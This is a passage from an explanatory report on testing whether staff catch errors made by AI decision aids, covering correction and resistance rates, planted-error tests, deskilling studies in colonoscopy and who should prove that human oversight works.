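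The correct answer is often missing for some cases, as it was in the bail study. Li and Wang discuss this problem, called partial verification, for thyroid lumps, which surgeons seldom remove if they look harmless. If a hospital tests its staff only on lumps that were removed and examined whole in a laboratory, it leaves out many of the cases in which the doctor and the software both wrongly judged the lump harmless. The hospital should therefore pick cases at random, including those where everyone agreed, and follow up the patients or have independent experts judge the cases.

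### Correction and resistance

Schemmer and colleagues set aside all cases in which the advice matches the initial judgement, because nobody can tell from these whether the person relied on it. From the remaining cases they calculate two rates:

- The correction rate is the share of initially wrong judgements that people correct after right advice. Schemmer and colleagues call it "relative AI reliance".
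- The resistance rate is the share of initially right judgements that people keep against wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues call it "relative self-reliance".

Suppose staff make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the advice is wrong in 100 of them.

| Initial judgement | Advice | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 750 | 750 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 150 | 120 | 30 |
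| Right | Wrong | 70 | 28 | 42 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The correction rate is 120 out of 150, or 80%. The resistance rate is 28 out of 70, or 40%. Staff overrode the advice in 58 cases, so the override rate is 5.8%. If staff had stuck with 120 of their 150 wrong judgements when the advice was right, instead of 30, the override rate would have been 14.8%, but the resistance rate would still have been 40%.

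Staff made 898 correct decisions with the software's advice. They would have made 820 without it, and the software alone would have made 900. Staff stopped 28 of the software's errors but added 30 of their own, so their oversight did not improve on the software's results.

Staff let 72 of the software's errors through, and the remedy depends on the reason. In 42 cases they had the right answer but abandoned it, so the employer should look at how the screen presents the advice and whether staff are afraid to disagree. In the other 30 they never had the right answer, so they may need training or better data.

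Neither rate means much without the other. A nurse who never changes her mind has a resistance rate of 100% and a correction rate of zero. If she changed her mind in a random 30% of disagreements, her correction rate would be about 30% and her resistance rate about 70%. The two rates therefore add up to about 100% for anyone who can't tell good advice from bad, and a higher total suggests some ability to do so. The total is 120% in the table but was only about 97% in the Swedish experiment on ear infections.

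Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The reviews were chosen so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a correction rate of 29.6% and a resistance rate of 71.9%. That means they changed their minds in 30% of disagreements when the advice was right and in 28% when it was wrong. They were probably just inclined to stick to their own answers, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice.

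Other participants also saw the words that had most influenced the AI. Their correction rate was higher, at 38.9%, a modest improvement that was only just statistically significant. Their resistance rate was about the same, at 69.5%.

Some designs improve one rate but worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to more correction than explanations based on features of the case, but to less resistance than no explanation at all. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found the opposite trade-off among 126 participants classifying images. Explanations shown with confidence scores made them better at resisting wrong advice but worse at accepting right advice. A vendor could make either design look successful by publishing only the rate that improved.

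These figures are a poor guide to how nurses or claims reviewers would perform. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people, and seven used a simulated AI. An employer that wants to know how its staff perform has to test them.

### Planted errors

Testing staff on a system's real errors is slow. If the software is wrong in one case in 100, staff must review about 5,000 cases to encounter 50 errors, and someone must then identify those errors. It is quicker to plant errors by mixing in cases with a known answer and a deliberately wrong output.

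Airport security uses a similar method for baggage screening. Software adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then displays a message after the screener responds that it was a test.

If staff catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 72%, so the employer can't be sure that staff catch even half. If they caught 120 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%.

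The test must also count how often staff reject correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected 60% of outputs at random would catch about 60% of the planted errors.

When staff miss a planted error, the employer should find out why. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring requires the overseer to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. For example, the planted error might be a denial that ignores a doctor's note on page 40 of the file. If the reviewer's screen doesn't include the note, training won't help her. If the screen includes it but she never opened page 40, she may have too little time. If she read the note and still agreed with the denial, she may need more clinical knowledge.

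Planted errors can endanger patients if staff fail to catch them. The risk is easiest to avoid where people work from files. An insurer can mix in copies of settled claims, and a radiology department can use past scans, as long as it keeps the test readings out of patients' records. On a ward, a planted false alarm would take a nurse away from a real patient, and a suppressed alarm could kill one, so hospitals should test responses to alerts in simulations. If an employer alters a live recommendation, it needs a safeguard that stops any wrong decision before it takes effect.

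The frequency of planted errors also matters, because reviewers who often see errors may look harder for them, as the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues may have done. Planting one error in every 200 cases would be closer to normal conditions, but an employer would then need 10,000 cases to plant 50 errors. Ten reviewers who each handle 80 cases a day would finish these in two and a half weeks, while a single reviewer would need about six months.

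Planted errors are least informative about rare faults. If staff catch all 20 planted mix-ups of patient records, their true catch rate could still be as low as about 84%. The employer also cannot plant errors that nobody has foreseen, so staff may do well on the test and still miss them.

### When managers use the results against staff

A log of initial judgements and missed errors also records each worker's mistakes. A nurse who takes part in such a test is therefore being monitored, and she may reasonably worry about who will read the log.

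If managers use it for discipline, staff have good reason to distort it. They may enter a vague initial judgement so they never appear to have changed their minds. They may also reject anything that looks slightly odd, which would raise their catch rate but make their decisions worse.

Managers would also often punish the wrong people. Suppose 20 reviewers each have a 60% chance of catching any planted error, and each sees 10 of them. There is about a two in three chance that at least one reviewer will catch three or fewer. That reviewer would look only half as good as the average in a ranking, purely because of bad luck.

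An employer can reduce these problems by reporting results only for teams and showing each person's results only to that person. A union or works council can have this written into an agreement. The employer then can't use the test to identify a reviewer who approves everything unread, but it can usually find out in other ways, such as by checking whether she opens the files.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

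The resistance rate can stay the same while staff lose skill. In the table above, staff were initially right in 70 of the 100 cases with wrong advice and kept to their judgement in 28. Suppose that after two years with the software they are initially right in only 50 of 100 such cases and keep to their judgement in 20. The resistance rate is still 40%, but they stop 20 errors instead of 28. A test must also track how often people are right before they see any advice.

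The main evidence that skill declines after AI is introduced comes from colonoscopy. In a 2025 study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths during the examination. As Sánchez explains, they looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A drop remained after adjustment for other factors.

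The result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible, according to Rogelberg (2025) in Fortune. But the study was observational, and Sánchez points out that the season, a different mix of patients or some other trend could also explain the drop. The Decoder notes that the study covered only one AI system and highly experienced doctors, so others may respond differently.

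The study also can't distinguish a loss of skill from a loss of effort. A doctor who is used to software pointing out growths may still be able to find them alone but search less carefully. The researchers suggested "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour", as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network.

A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The outcome measured was the number of patients in whom a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

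| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after having the AI than before.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other colonoscopies during the months after its introduction, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any decline may therefore be temporary.

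The Norwegian study is weaker evidence against a loss of skill than it looks. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

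Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline over three years. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster than before. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some loss of skill from using AI.

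Since the studies disagree, an employer should measure how well its own staff perform unaided before it introduces a system. Once everyone uses the system, the employer has no unaided work to compare against.

### Practice without the system

The Decoder reports that after the Polish study, experts called for training, performance monitoring and regular practice without AI. None of the three colonoscopy studies was designed to test a remedy, but they offer some hints about what might help.

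The simplest remedy is to have staff handle some cases unaided, but this may not be enough to maintain their skill. The Polish doctors carried out an average of 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the three months after it was introduced, and their detection rate still fell, though the AI may not have caused the fall.

Having doctors handle some cases without AI can also harm patients. In the colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors who worked without AI found precancerous growths in about 14 fewer of every 100 patients than doctors who used it. The harm is small if the software helps as little as it helped the experienced Norwegian doctors.

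Staff who read images can practise without depriving patients of the AI. A radiologist can read a scan alone and record her judgement before seeing the AI's marks. She gets practice, the patient benefits from both readings, and the hospital gets the initial judgement it needs for testing. This is harder during a colonoscopy, because the doctor would have to examine the bowel a second time with the software on.

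Rotation moves people into work without the system for weeks or months at a time. The Norwegian doctors did something similar in the final phase, when most of them performed dozens of colonoscopies without AI. The results fit the idea that a long unaided period restores any lost skill, but the study had no comparison group that kept using the AI, so the doctors may have had no loss to recover from. Rotation also requires work that people still do without the system. A claims reviewer, for example, might spend a few months on appeals, where she has to build a case from the patient's file.

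Simulation lets workers practise catching errors that are too rare or too dangerous to rehearse on the job. Pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, and readers in the British breast screening programme test themselves on sets of difficult past mammograms. Simulation can preserve the ability to find an error, but people in a simulator expect something to go wrong. A nurse who catches every fault in a simulation may still stop looking for faults on a busy shift, so simulation helps more with lost skill than with lapses in effort.

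Trainees may never acquire the skill. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with the AI, but after adjustment, their unaided performance was no better than before they had used it, so using it had apparently taught them little. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving the software to trainees first because they benefit most. A hospital that follows this advice should check that its trainees can manage without the software.

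### Who has to prove that oversight works

In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the intended oversight. He argues that such policies do more harm than good because they make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff.

Green wants institutions to bear the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it plans. It could go ahead only if a democratic review approved its case.

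The evidence an agency needs to show that oversight works depends on what it claims oversight will achieve. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims. The first is handover, where people take over when the system fails, and an agency can test this by staging a failure. The second is error detection, which it can test by planting errors. The third is synergy, where people and the system do better together than either does alone. To show synergy, the agency has to compare people alone, the system alone, and the two together on the same kind of cases.

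The main objection to Green's proposal is that proof can be slow and expensive. The Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening needed more than 100,000 women, and a small clinic could not run a trial that size. During the wait for results, patients go without a system that might have helped them, and the vendor may update the software before the trial ends.

Green's proposal could also favour existing practice even if nobody has tested it. If nurses on an advice line miss one heart attack in ten without software, waiting for proof before introducing it may not be the cautious choice. Li and Wang recommend comparing the existing diagnostic process with the same process plus AI, which would hold both to the same standard.

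Some tests of oversight take little staff time. If an insurer plants 50 wrong denials among the cases its reviewers check, and they spend six minutes on each, the test takes five hours of their time. Even if an expert needs an hour to prepare each case, the total is only 55 hours. Small organisations could share test cases. If only a large trial could show whether oversight works, an agency could start at a few sites and commit to stopping by a fixed date unless the results are good.

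The agency should not count human oversight as a safeguard until it has tested how many of the software's errors its staff catch. If the software wrongly stops benefits in 5% of cases, the agency should ask whether it would accept that error rate with nobody checking.
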